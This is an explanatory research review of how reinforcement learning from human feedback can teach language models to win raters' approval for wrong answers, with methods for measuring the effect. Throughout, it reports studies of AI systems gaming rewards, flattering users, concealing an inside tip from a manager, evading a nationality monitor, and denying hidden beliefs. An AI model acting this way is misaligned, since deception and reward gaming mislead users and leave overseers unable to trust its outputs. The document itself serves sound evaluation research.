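# When AI systems can mislead the human raters who train and judge them

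## How human ratings train a language model

A large language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of human writing (pre-training), then adjust it to make its answers more helpful, more accurate or less harmful. This second stage relies heavily on human raters, who read the model's answers and say which are better. Training then moves the model towards the kind of answer the raters preferred. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes as the dominant technique for fitting a pre-trained model to human goals.

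A rater can approve an answer that is wrong. Someone with a few minutes to judge a long argument or a computer program will sometimes do so, and the training process cannot tell that approval from a well-founded one. The worry is that a model trained this way gets better at winning approval for wrong answers, although nobody set out to teach it that. To discuss this at all, one has to keep two words apart. Correctness is whether an answer is right by the best available check. Approval is whether a rater accepts the answer or prefers it to another. (A rater, here, is a person whose judgment developers use to train or evaluate a model. A user is someone who uses the product, and who may also leave feedback.)

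### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a rule that calculates the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. A person could score each attempt, but such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for anyone to watch.

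The researchers trained a second model to predict the person's judgment and let it do most of the scoring. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one that showed the better behaviour, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found them much easier to give consistently than scores. The second model, a neural network, learned to predict the contractors' choices, and its predictions served as the reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

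The reward model is the network that predicts human ratings. It gives each clip or answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, while a one-point lead means about 73 percent and a two-point lead about 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

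That procedure does not check whether the rater chose well. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time. Random errors tend to average out over many comparisons, but errors that many raters make in the same direction do not, because they look the same as preferences in the data.

### Optimising the language model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to pre-trained language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and its version is a good one to follow step by step.

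The researchers began with a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a distribution over the possible responses to a prompt, and the model before RLHF is called the base policy. Raters received a post with two summaries and picked the better one; the published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. The researchers then built a reward model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number to a copy of the summariser, and trained it to predict the raters' picks. In the last step, which ran without human involvement, the policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored each one as a whole, and a standard algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's output and repeat the process.

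The reward in the last step also includes a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The penalty for each answer is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become, multiplied by a constant that the developers choose. An answer that the trained policy gives ten times as often as the base policy did loses about 2.3 times that constant, and an answer it gives a hundred times as often loses about 4.6 times the constant. The average of this logarithm over the trained policy's answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another.

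Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into a single type of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are reliable. In an experiment with an artificial reward for cheerful text, Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the policy drift further led to higher reward but less natural writing. However, the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from its starting point, so it is the same for a shift towards truer answers as for an equally large shift towards more convincing false ones. Optimisation pressure is how hard training pushes the policy towards high reward and away from its starting point, and a weaker penalty allows more of it.

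A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N answers from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change. The pressure toward high scores comes entirely from selection, so it rises with N. The method can only find answers that the base policy already produces. An answer that the policy gives once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6 percent chance of appearing among 16 draws and about a 63 percent chance among 1,000.

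Some newer methods drop the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which Coyne describes as increasingly popular, trains the policy directly on raters' comparisons, so the raters' errors still affect the policy.

### What the raters of 2019 rewarded

Early work on summaries soon ran into a problem with raters. Ziegler and colleagues told their raters to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying. After training on 60,000 human labels, the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96 percent of the time for the posts and 84 percent for the articles, which worried the researchers.

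A benign explanation for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. By the researchers' own count, 26 of 30 post summaries and 29 of 30 article summaries from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. So this was not a case of raters approving falsehoods. But accuracy does not explain why raters preferred copied sentences to what people had written. The researchers suspected that raters were checking mainly for copying, which is quick and lets them get through more work. They also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose labels had trained it, since a good result may only mean that the model has fitted those people's habits.

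Stiennon and colleagues responded by working much more closely with their raters, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Raters then agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of a sample of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73 percent). Raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had only learned by imitation. Careful supervision of raters helps where the researchers can judge the task themselves, but it helps less where the researchers would be fooled too.

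### Three rewards

The discussion so far has run together several things that one might call "the reward". Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate them:

- **R\*** is what the developers truly want, such as the correctness of an answer. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, which makes it too expensive for training at scale.
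- **R-human** is what people say when they evaluate an answer in practice, individually and under time pressure.
- **R-train** is the automatic stand-in that training actually optimises, usually a reward model fitted to human ratings.

In the programming experiment, a program earns R\* if it passes all the tests that come with the problem. R-human is the verdict of a student who has ten minutes to look at the program. R-train measures whether the program passes the two simplest tests, which the researchers chose to resemble the checks students write for themselves.

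Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on R-train without doing what the developers wanted. People can often see the problem immediately and reject the output. Wen and colleagues cite a summariser trained on an automatic measure, which scored well but wrote barely readable text. The problem is harder to catch when an answer scores well on both R-train and R-human but is wrong by R\*, because the people who would otherwise reject the answer believe it is right. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF led to such answers in their experiments. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, have seriously challenged that evidence with a partial replication, but they accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

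All this assumes that a rating can be right or wrong. Coyne points out that raters may stand in for the designers' own judgment, supply evidence about some fact, or have a say in how the system should behave because they represent the public. If the question is which of two poems is more pleasing, there may be no R\* apart from what people prefer. The worry is clearest when ratings serve as evidence about a fact, such as whether a program works.

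OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the work on video clips, describes an early example of the harder case. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Here R\* is an object in the robot's grip, R-human is a clip that looks like a grasp, and R-train is the learned prediction of how people will judge the clip. The policy did well on the last two and failed on the first. It could learn this behavior without a model of the rater's mind, because movements that looked right from one angle earned reward and training made them more frequent. The researchers knew what the raters were missing, so they were able to fix the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene that helped raters estimate depth.

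### Early warnings

Paul Christiano, who had led the work on video clips, described the general worry in March 2019. His essay *What failure looks like* contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are hard to measure. In one example, which he credits to Wei Dai, persuading someone is the easy goal and helping that person work out what is true is the hard one. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whichever works, but this trial and error does not show whether Bob ought to vote for her. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal, since it can search through an enormous number of strategies for whatever improves the measure. He thought people would notice and fix the bad measures for a while, until the systems became too complex for that. The essay covers measurable proxies of every kind, including corporate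 profits and reported crime, so human ratings are only one instance of the problem.

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, came closer to the case of raters. She asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no references and only such tests as a child can devise. Some applicants are Saints, who want to help. Sycophants will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and Schemers want the company for purposes of their own. All of them can pass the interview. The child stands for the people who train a very capable model, and her point is that fallible evaluators will sometimes approve bad behaviour because it superficially seems good. A model that advises on investments might learn to put clients into Ponzi schemes, since the reported returns look excellent. Raters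 who discover this can withdraw their approval, but she saw no way to be sure whether the model would then become honest or merely better at covering its tracks. (Her "Sycophant" is any model that pursues approval. Sycophancy in the narrower sense used below means endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear, even where it is false.)

Cotra also described optimists' replies. Rewarding honest answers where people can check them may well produce a model that also answers honestly where they can't, because honesty could be the easiest policy for training to find. Models might also be rewarded for exposing one another's faults. Both essays were forecasts about models that did not yet exist, and neither reported an experiment on the question.

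### The argument in five premises

The worry can be written as an argument whose steps evidence can bear on separately:

1. Raters approve some wrong answers, and they do so in patterned ways.
2. The reward model takes over those patterns.
3. Optimising against the reward model makes wrong answers that fit the patterns more common or more convincing.
4. What fools the reward model also fools people.
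5. The effect grows with the capability of the model.

Once a model passes some level of capability, training it on human approval stops making its answers more correct on tasks that people cannot easily check, and people do not notice.

Suppose raters tend to trust answers containing exact figures. A reward model fitted to their choices will then score such answers higher, even when the figures are made up. Optimising the policy against that reward model will make it produce more of them. If readers outside the training process share the raters' trust, the false answers will persuade them too, and a more capable model will invent figures that are harder to catch. Any of these steps could fail even if the earlier ones hold. Raters' errors might be mostly random. The KL penalty might keep the policy from producing many more figures. People might find the habit tiresome and start checking,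 in which case the fourth premise fails and the result is ordinary reward hacking that someone will notice and fix.

The fifth premise extends the argument from present models to future ones. A more capable model is better at constructing a convincing wrong answer, but it is also better at finding the right one, and when raters can recognise a right answer, giving one is the more direct way to win approval. The argument therefore holds only if, on tasks people cannot easily check, skill at constructing convincing wrong answers eventually matters more than skill at finding right ones.

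None of the premises requires a model to want to deceive anyone, or to have goals of its own the way Cotra's Schemers do. The robot arm met the first four premises without either.

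## Misleading, flattery, persuasion and deception told apart

Suppose a model answers a history question wrongly, gives a confident explanation, and the rater approves. The answer has misled her. One might also say that the model flattered her, persuaded her or deceived her, but each of these words claims something different, and a transcript of the exchange may not contain the evidence for it. Four questions separate the cases:

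1. Is the claim false?
2. Does a person believe it?
3. Did training produce the behaviour without anyone intending it?
4. Does the model represent the truth it fails to tell?

A gold label settles whether the claim is false. Finding out whether a person believes it requires testing an actual person, since a high score from the reward model is only a prediction. Finding out whether training produced the behaviour requires comparing the model before and after training, and looking at what the developers asked for. It is hardest to establish whether the model represents the truth. In the table, "either" means that the notion applies whatever the answer.

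| Notion | False claim? | Does a person believe it? | Unintended product of training? | Does the model represent the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended sophistry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Intended sophistry | Yes | Yes | No | Either |
| Sycophancy | Usually | Usually beforehand | Either | Either |
| Persuasion | Either | Yes | Either | Either |
| Deception | Usually | The attempt is enough | Either | Yes |
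| Reward hacking that fools only the reward model | Yes, or the work is poor | No | Yes | Either |

### Sophistry, unintended and intended

Wen and colleagues use the term "unintended sophistry" for a model becoming better at convincing people of wrong answers although nobody set out to train it to. If a base policy fooled raters with 40 percent of its wrong answers and still fools them with 40 percent after RLHF, the raters have a problem, but training did not cause it. A single misleading answer therefore cannot establish unintended sophistry.

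In intended sophistry, developers put the request for misleading behaviour into the prompt, the training data or the reward. Wen and colleagues list examples from earlier research. One team prompted a model to deceive its human readers subtly. Another fine-tuned a model to write code with hidden vulnerabilities whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and a third designed flawed rewards that guided a model towards known faults such as flattery. Only the team with the deceptive prompt tested whether the model misled people. Such studies are easier to run because the experimenters know what to look for. They show what a model can do when asked to mislead, but not whether ordinary training produces the same behaviour without a request.

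Reward hacking that exploits only the reward model doesn't mislead any person. An AI steering a boat in a video game learned to circle endlessly and hit the same target, and a language model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site learned to write longer and worse replies. Wen and colleagues class both as non-misleading. They add that misleading people is harder to learn, because training uses the reward model's scores, not the judgments of the people who will later evaluate the answers. To mislead those people, a model must learn a trick that works on both them and the reward model.

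### Flattery and persuasion

Sycophancy is popularly defined as a tendency to match the user's beliefs rather than the truth, a definition that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) turns this into a formula, where c is the user's claim, y is the model's response and y\* is the true answer. Agreement is sycophantic if y = c while y\* ≠ c, and genuine if all three are the same. For example, if a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model says yes, its agreement is sycophantic.

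The formula is easy to apply, but taken alone it also counts as sycophantic a model that can't subtract and would have answered 5 to any user. The same paper's verbal description is stricter because it requires the user's claim to contradict the answer the model would otherwise have given. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a broader definition that does not require a factual error. Groundless praise or a failure to correct the user can count if affirming the user displaces independent judgment, but politeness and warmth alone do not. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that a single sycophancy score can hide different causes, which may need different remedies.

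Sycophancy requires a user whose opinion the model can pick up from the conversation, whereas sophistry can lead a rater to accept a bad proof they had no prior view about. A sycophantic answer can win approval by agreeing with users, which tends to leave their beliefs unchanged. The two overlap when raters reward agreement with their own mistakes and training makes such agreement more common.

To persuade someone is to change what they believe or do by telling them something. Persuasion can serve the truth, as when a clear proof convinces a reader or a doctor gets a patient to take a medicine that works. If RLHF only made correct answers easier to follow, raters would approve more of them and everyone would benefit. Greater persuasiveness is a concern to the extent that it also applies to wrong answers, so the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that raters approve) is more informative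 here than the overall approval rate.

### Misleading without intending to

Definitions of deception differ mainly in what they require of the deceiver. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, but they do not strictly require that it have the goal of causing those beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define deception more narrowly, as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Unintended sophistry may well meet the broad definition but not the narrow one. Below, "deception" has the narrow sense, and "misleading" covers any output that leaves a person with a false belief.

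Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, though its owner thinks it needs the toilet. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. One way to find out whether the dog is more like the poker player is to see what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned a habit.

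Ordinary RLHF can teach a policy to give misleading answers in the same way the dog learned to whine. When raters approve an answer because of an invented figure, the policy receives only a higher score. The procedure doesn't require the policy to represent the raters, their beliefs or the fact that the figure is wrong.

The same behaviour could have a more elaborate cause. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a reward favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to conceal its reasons or acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues expect the reflex because the task was so narrow, but they think confirming this would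 require further investigation.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran something like the sceptical-owner test on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system that had acted on an inside tip and then had to answer a question about it in a report to a manager. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about it than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. A fixed habit of denial would not explain this difference. But the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones.

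Role-play makes such results harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt in which a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. The model denied the breach, but it also narrated its own posture and expression, as a novelist would. Although it represented the truth and stated a falsehood, it may not have been trying to fool anyone.

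Smith and colleagues think developers can probably deal with sycophancy by measuring it and adjusting the training, whereas a model that deceives strategically might try to subvert the measurement. Unintended sophistry can be hard to measure even if the model does nothing to evade measurement, because someone has to know the right answer, and on the hardest tasks nobody available may know it.

### Hard cases

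A model may write a fluent proof containing an error it cannot detect. A rater who accepts the proof believes something false, but the model has withheld nothing. Under the definitions in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), this would be inaccuracy, meaning a false belief, rather than lying, which requires a statement that departs from the model's belief. It can still be unintended sophistry if RLHF made the model's wrong proofs more convincing. Training a model to state only what it believes would not prevent such proofs.

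A correct answer can also come with an invented quotation. The rater is right to accept the answer, and a measure based only on the final answer counts the response as a success. But the quotation is also a claim, and it is false, so one has to ask the four questions about each claim separately.

It is hard to establish whether training encourages inventions of this kind. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested twelve checkpoints (saved stages of a model's training) on 900 questions. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8 percent to 56.7 percent with post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models. A simple preference model, given only surface features of the citations and no information about whether the works existed, preferred the post-trained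 output 86 percent of the time because it cited more. These results fit the idea that training rewards answers for looking well sourced, but they also fit the explanation that the models had learned to follow instructions, including the instruction to cite. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it did not, and he concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven.

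Offering a program as a solution amounts to claiming, without words, that it works, even if it passes the rater's tests and fails others. The classification depends partly on the rater, because if she had tried a larger input and seen the program crash, the same program would have been ordinary reward hacking. She also can't tell from her tests whether training has shaped the program to pass simple checks or it is a decent attempt with a bug. That requires a comparison with the base policy. Wen and colleagues observed that wrong programs written after RLHF could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while those written before it typically failed the first. This difference would point to training as the cause if the training set-up was sound, which is disputed.

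By the formula above, agreement with a user who is right is genuine. But the model might have agreed with any claim the user made, and one exchange does not reveal this. Testing for it requires a second exchange in which the user makes a different claim, to see whether the model's answer changes to match. A rater who sees only the original exchange will correctly approve the answer, and her approval will reinforce whichever habit produced it.

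An answer that omits its uncertainty can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a model states the date of a treaty with complete confidence but gives a different date each time someone asks. Even if the date is right, the reader will rely on the answer too much. Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude omissions from their benchmark, and under their rules this model would have no belief about the date, so its answer could not count as a lie. The four questions cover this case only if we treat the confident tone as a claim in its own right.

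### How far "unintended" stretches

Many cases lie between a developer who asks for deception and one who does everything properly. A developer may reward a known weakness to see what happens. She may knowingly choose a crude reward that leaves gaps because a better one costs too much. Or she may mean to reward programs for passing twenty tests but, through a typing error, reward them for passing one. That error encourages misleading programs even though nobody wanted them.

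She did not want the result, so calling it unintended is accurate. But that shows little about RLHF done competently, which is usually what the claim is about. So it helps to ask both whether anyone wanted the behaviour and whether it would still appear with the mistake corrected. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll criticise Wen and colleagues' set-up on the second point, reporting major bugs in it. A faulty training run still provides some evidence about the effects of mistakes, which developers outside research also make.

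Incentives in the prompt also make the distinction less clear. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) calls a customer-service model's deception "emergent" if the prompt gives the model a business reason to deny a refund but no instruction to lie, and "instructed" if the prompt tells it to deny the refund and invent an explanation. "Emergent" here therefore does not mean that the behaviour arose from training alone. Adding an instruction to an incentive can have a large effect. When Shkolnikov told the trading models which misleading account to give, their preference for concealment rose by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with a prompt that supplied only a goal and a reason to conceal.

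### Checking whether a model knew better

To show that a model lied, we first have to establish what it believes, and the most direct way is to ask it. Ren and colleagues ask the model each question three times in neutral wording, add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and credit it with a belief only if its answers are consistent. They compare that belief with the model's answer to an earlier prompt that gave it an incentive to say something else. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark that extends this idea to whole conversations with customers. Before each conversation, the model has to state correctly what the policy entitles the customer to, and only the cases it gets right count towards its deception score. An honest condition, without the conflicting incentive, measures how often the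 model makes false claims anyway.

A model that answers correctly in one setting may not hold the same belief in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise. They think the instructions had changed what Gemini believed, in which case it was not lying when it claimed to be Qwen. A model may also report a choice it never made. Shkolnikov asked models to choose one of ten options secretly and reveal it later. Every run was identical up to the later question, yet the answers spread across all ten options, so the models had not made a choice beforehand. A false answer can also result from chance, because models usually pick each word by sampling from a set of probabilities. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, models sometimes gave the false answer while assigning a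 higher probability to the true one.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) sort the possible evidence of a model's belief into its behaviour, its internal activity and how the belief arose. They do not claim that any one approach is sufficient. They trained thirteen models to act on something hidden and deny it. One kind of model assumed that its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French but, when asked, said it had no information about the user's gender. The reasoning it wrote out before answering stated the belief.

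Lie detectors that had done well on models instructed to lie did badly on these. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a detector that reads internal activity, and from 0.85 to 0.50 for one that uses the probabilities of yes and no answers. Guessing would score 0.5. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases in which the belief was visible in that reasoning.

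That kind of selection is hard to avoid because researchers can only test a lie detector on lies they have already identified by some other method. Lies that no method can detect never enter the test. Negative results are also hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues reported that a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, detected deliberately planted faults but did little better than chance on their own model. Naboulsi treats such a failure as a sign that the probe did not transfer from one task to another. The model may have represented the error in a form the probe missed, or it may not have represented it at all.

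## Measuring the gap between approval and correctness during training

To measure unintended sophistry, researchers have the model answer the same questions before and after training, and human raters judge the answers without seeing the answer key. The raters' verdicts can change between the two rounds for several reasons, some of them harmless, and three rates help to distinguish these reasons.

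Correctness, C, is the share of the model's answers that are right. Raters approve a share h of the right answers (the hit rate) and a share f of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). Adding up the approved answers of both kinds gives approval:

A = hC + f(1 − C)

A rater makes an error by rejecting a right answer or approving a wrong one, so the error rate is

E = (1 − h)C + f(1 − C)

The term f(1 − C), which appears in both formulas, is the share of all answers that are wrong but approved. This share matters most to anyone who acts on the raters' verdicts.

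### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented.

| | C | h | f | A | E | Wrong but approved, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| After training | 50% | 85% | 60% | 72.5% | 37.5% | 30% |
| After training, if correctness also rises | 80% | 85% | 60% | 80% | 24% | 12% |

In the top two rows, approval has risen by 12.5 points and correctness has not moved, so the approval-correctness gap is 12.5 points. A developer who sees only the approval figures will conclude that training worked.

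The gap alone does not show that anyone was misled, since approval also rises when right answers become clearer. If h had risen to 100 percent and f had stayed at 40 percent, the gap would have been 10 points even though the error rate would have fallen from 30 to 20 percent. In the table, however, wrong answers account for 10 of the gap's 12.5 points.

### Poorer judgment or greater leniency

Raters may approve more wrong answers because they have become more lenient. Their hit rate, the share of correct answers they approve, rose too, as it would if they were approving more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, measures leniency separately from the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

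Imagine that each answer leaves the rater with an impression of how sound it is. Right answers leave a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. She approves whatever exceeds her threshold, so lowering the threshold raises h and f together. Her ability to tell the groups apart is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between their averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Before training, d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10. After training, it is 1.036 − 0.253, or about 0.78. The raters have become more lenient and worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If their threshold alone had moved, a false positive rate of 60 percent would have come with a hit rate of about 91 percent, not 85.

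Stricter instructions can make raters less lenient, but won't help them regain their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With d′ at 0.78, raters strict enough to bring f back down to 40 percent would approve only about 70 percent of right answers, down from 80 percent.

The calculation assumes that raters' impressions of right answers vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. Researchers can't test this with a single pair of h and f, but if raters also report their confidence, researchers can treat each confidence level as a threshold and calculate several pairs.

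### If the answers get better too

In the bottom row of the table, h and f are the same as after the first training run, but correctness has risen to 80 percent. The error rate falls to 24 percent, which is lower than before training. Approved wrong answers fall from 20 percent of all answers to 12 percent. Approval rises by less than correctness does, so the approval-correctness gap is now minus 10 points. But raters approve 60 percent of wrong answers, compared with 40 percent before training.

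Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. It helps someone who asks the model thousands of routine questions, but for someone who relies on raters to catch the remaining errors, each error is more likely to get through. If those errors do serious harm, the overall reduction in errors may not make up for this. A study therefore has to report C, h and f separately, since both E and the gap can improve while wrong answers become more convincing.

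### The composition effect

Even a real rise in f does not necessarily mean that the model has learned to mislead. In another invented case, the base policy gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. Raters approve 20 percent of the 30 blatant errors and 70 percent of the 20 subtle ones. They therefore approve 6 + 14 = 20 of the 50 wrong answers, so f is 40 percent.

Training then teaches the model to correctly answer 25 of the questions on which it used to make blatant errors, and leaves every other answer unchanged. Raters approve 1 of the 5 remaining blatant errors and 14 of the 20 subtle ones, so f is now 15 out of 25, or 60 percent. It has risen by the same amount as in the first example, although no wrong answer has become more convincing. This composition effect occurs because f is an average over the remaining errors, and a better model's remaining errors tend to be harder to spot. Signal detection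 doesn't remove the problem. If h stays at 80 percent, d′ falls from 1.10 to 0.59, even though neither the raters nor the remaining wrong answers have changed.

The usual correction, which Wen and colleagues use, is to compute f only on questions that both versions of the model get wrong. The invented case has 25 such questions. Raters approve 15 of the answers both before and after training, so the apparent effect disappears.

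This controls for the mix of questions but not the mix of errors. A program that fails one test and a program that fails all of them both count as wrong, but a rater will more easily miss the fault in the first. A more capable model will write more near misses even if it has learned nothing about raters. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the program written after training passed 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests and the earlier program passed none. In another, the later program passed 26.8 percent and the earlier one 58.3 percent, yet the later one fooled the rater. Near misses could explain the first example but not the second, so a study of programs should also match wrong answers by how wrong they are.

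Matching on questions has two further limitations. The questions that both versions fail are probably harder than average, so the result may not apply to other questions. Matching also excludes questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong, which is where one would look for evidence that training had made answers more plausible but less accurate.

### Designing the measurement

The answer key must come from a source more reliable than the raters. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, several people with no time limit had decided which answer was right, while the raters had three minutes. For programs, the key was a set of tests, with an average of 34 per problem.

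Even a few mistakes in the answer key can distort the measured f. Suppose that 5 percent of the key's labels are wrong, and that raters approve 85 percent of correct answers (h) and 60 percent of wrong ones (the true f), with both rates staying the same as the model improves. When the model gets half the questions right, the measured f is about 61 percent. When it gets 95 percent right, the measured f is 72.5 percent, because half of the answers that the key marks as wrong are right, and raters approve most of those. As the model improves, mistakes in the key make up a larger share of its apparent errors, so someone should recheck by hand the approved answers that the key marks as wrong.

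Raters shouldn't know which version of the model wrote an answer, and nobody should judge the same question twice, since the second attempt is easier. Wen and colleagues followed both rules. The raters should also be different people from those whose ratings trained the reward model because, as Ziegler and colleagues pointed out, a model can fit one group's habits.

Several raters should judge each answer, to distinguish an answer that one tired person approved by mistake from one that misleads most people. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, a single rater agreed with a researcher about 78 percent of the time on one set of comparisons, while the combined verdict of at least three raters agreed about 84 percent of the time. But combining verdicts does not remove the mistakes that raters share.

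Raters also change over a long project. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included the same kind of comparison, between the original summariser's output and human-written summaries, in most batches of work. A shift in the results would have meant that the raters' standards were changing, but the results stayed roughly constant. A study that rates checkpoints months apart needs a similar check.

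A before-and-after comparison has only two points. With five or six checkpoints, one can plot C, h and f against the KL divergence from the base policy, or against N for best-of-N, to see whether f rises steadily with optimisation pressure and whether correctness stops rising at some point while approval keeps rising.

N can be converted to KL divergence, which for best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Researchers normally use this bound as the value, which is about 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.2 for N = 512. But the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar effect, so the two need separate plots. The methods looked much more alike when plotted against the reward model's score.

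A control run helps show whether flawed ratings are the cause. Researchers train a second copy of the base policy in the same way, but reward it for being correct according to the answer key. If f rises as much in this copy, the flawed reward is not the cause. Wen and colleagues ran such a control and had people judge its answers to 160 of their 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the ordinary reward. But the control's explanations on the reading task were also less convincing in general, because its reward did not depend on them, and raters often marked themselves unsure. So part of the difference may arise because the control was not trained in how to explain its answers, right or wrong.

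A main run can be unsound even when its control succeeds, so researchers have to check directly that the policy can reach the right answer and that the reward model can recognise it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that, on the reading task, the policy received too little of most stories to find the right answer, and the reward model received none of the story.

The sample size needed is easy to underestimate because only wrong answers count toward f. With 100 wrong answers from each version and f near 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, which is small enough to detect a rise from 40 to 60 percent but not one from 40 to 50. With 400 wrong answers from each, the margin is about 7 points, but a model that is right 80 percent of the time has to answer 2,000 questions to produce that many. Pairing the answers by question may narrow the margin, while having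 few raters widens it.

To save effort, Wen and colleagues selected a sample of questions. They took 200 on which the two versions were both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, and 50 on which only one version was right. They then reweighted the results to estimate the overall rates.

Raters' time and confidence are also worth recording. If raters spend less time on its answers after training, f may have risen only because they stopped checking. Wen and colleagues' programming raters spent slightly more time on the trained model's answers, 558 seconds compared with 540.

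Confidence is harder to measure, because payment affects it. Those raters earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75 percent confidence, they earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and they earned $2 for saying they were unsure. A rater who thought the odds were even could expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75 percent confidence and $2 from admitting that she didn't know. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from choosing the unsure option, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

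### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers have plotted the quality of a model's output against optimisation pressure since 2020, usually with something other than correctness on the vertical axis.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some stayed close to the base policy and others moved far from it. Raters compared each one's summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the raters' preference fell increasingly below the reward model's predictions, and eventually raters liked the summaries less as the reward rose, a decline called overoptimisation. One policy in the series reached a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final policies.

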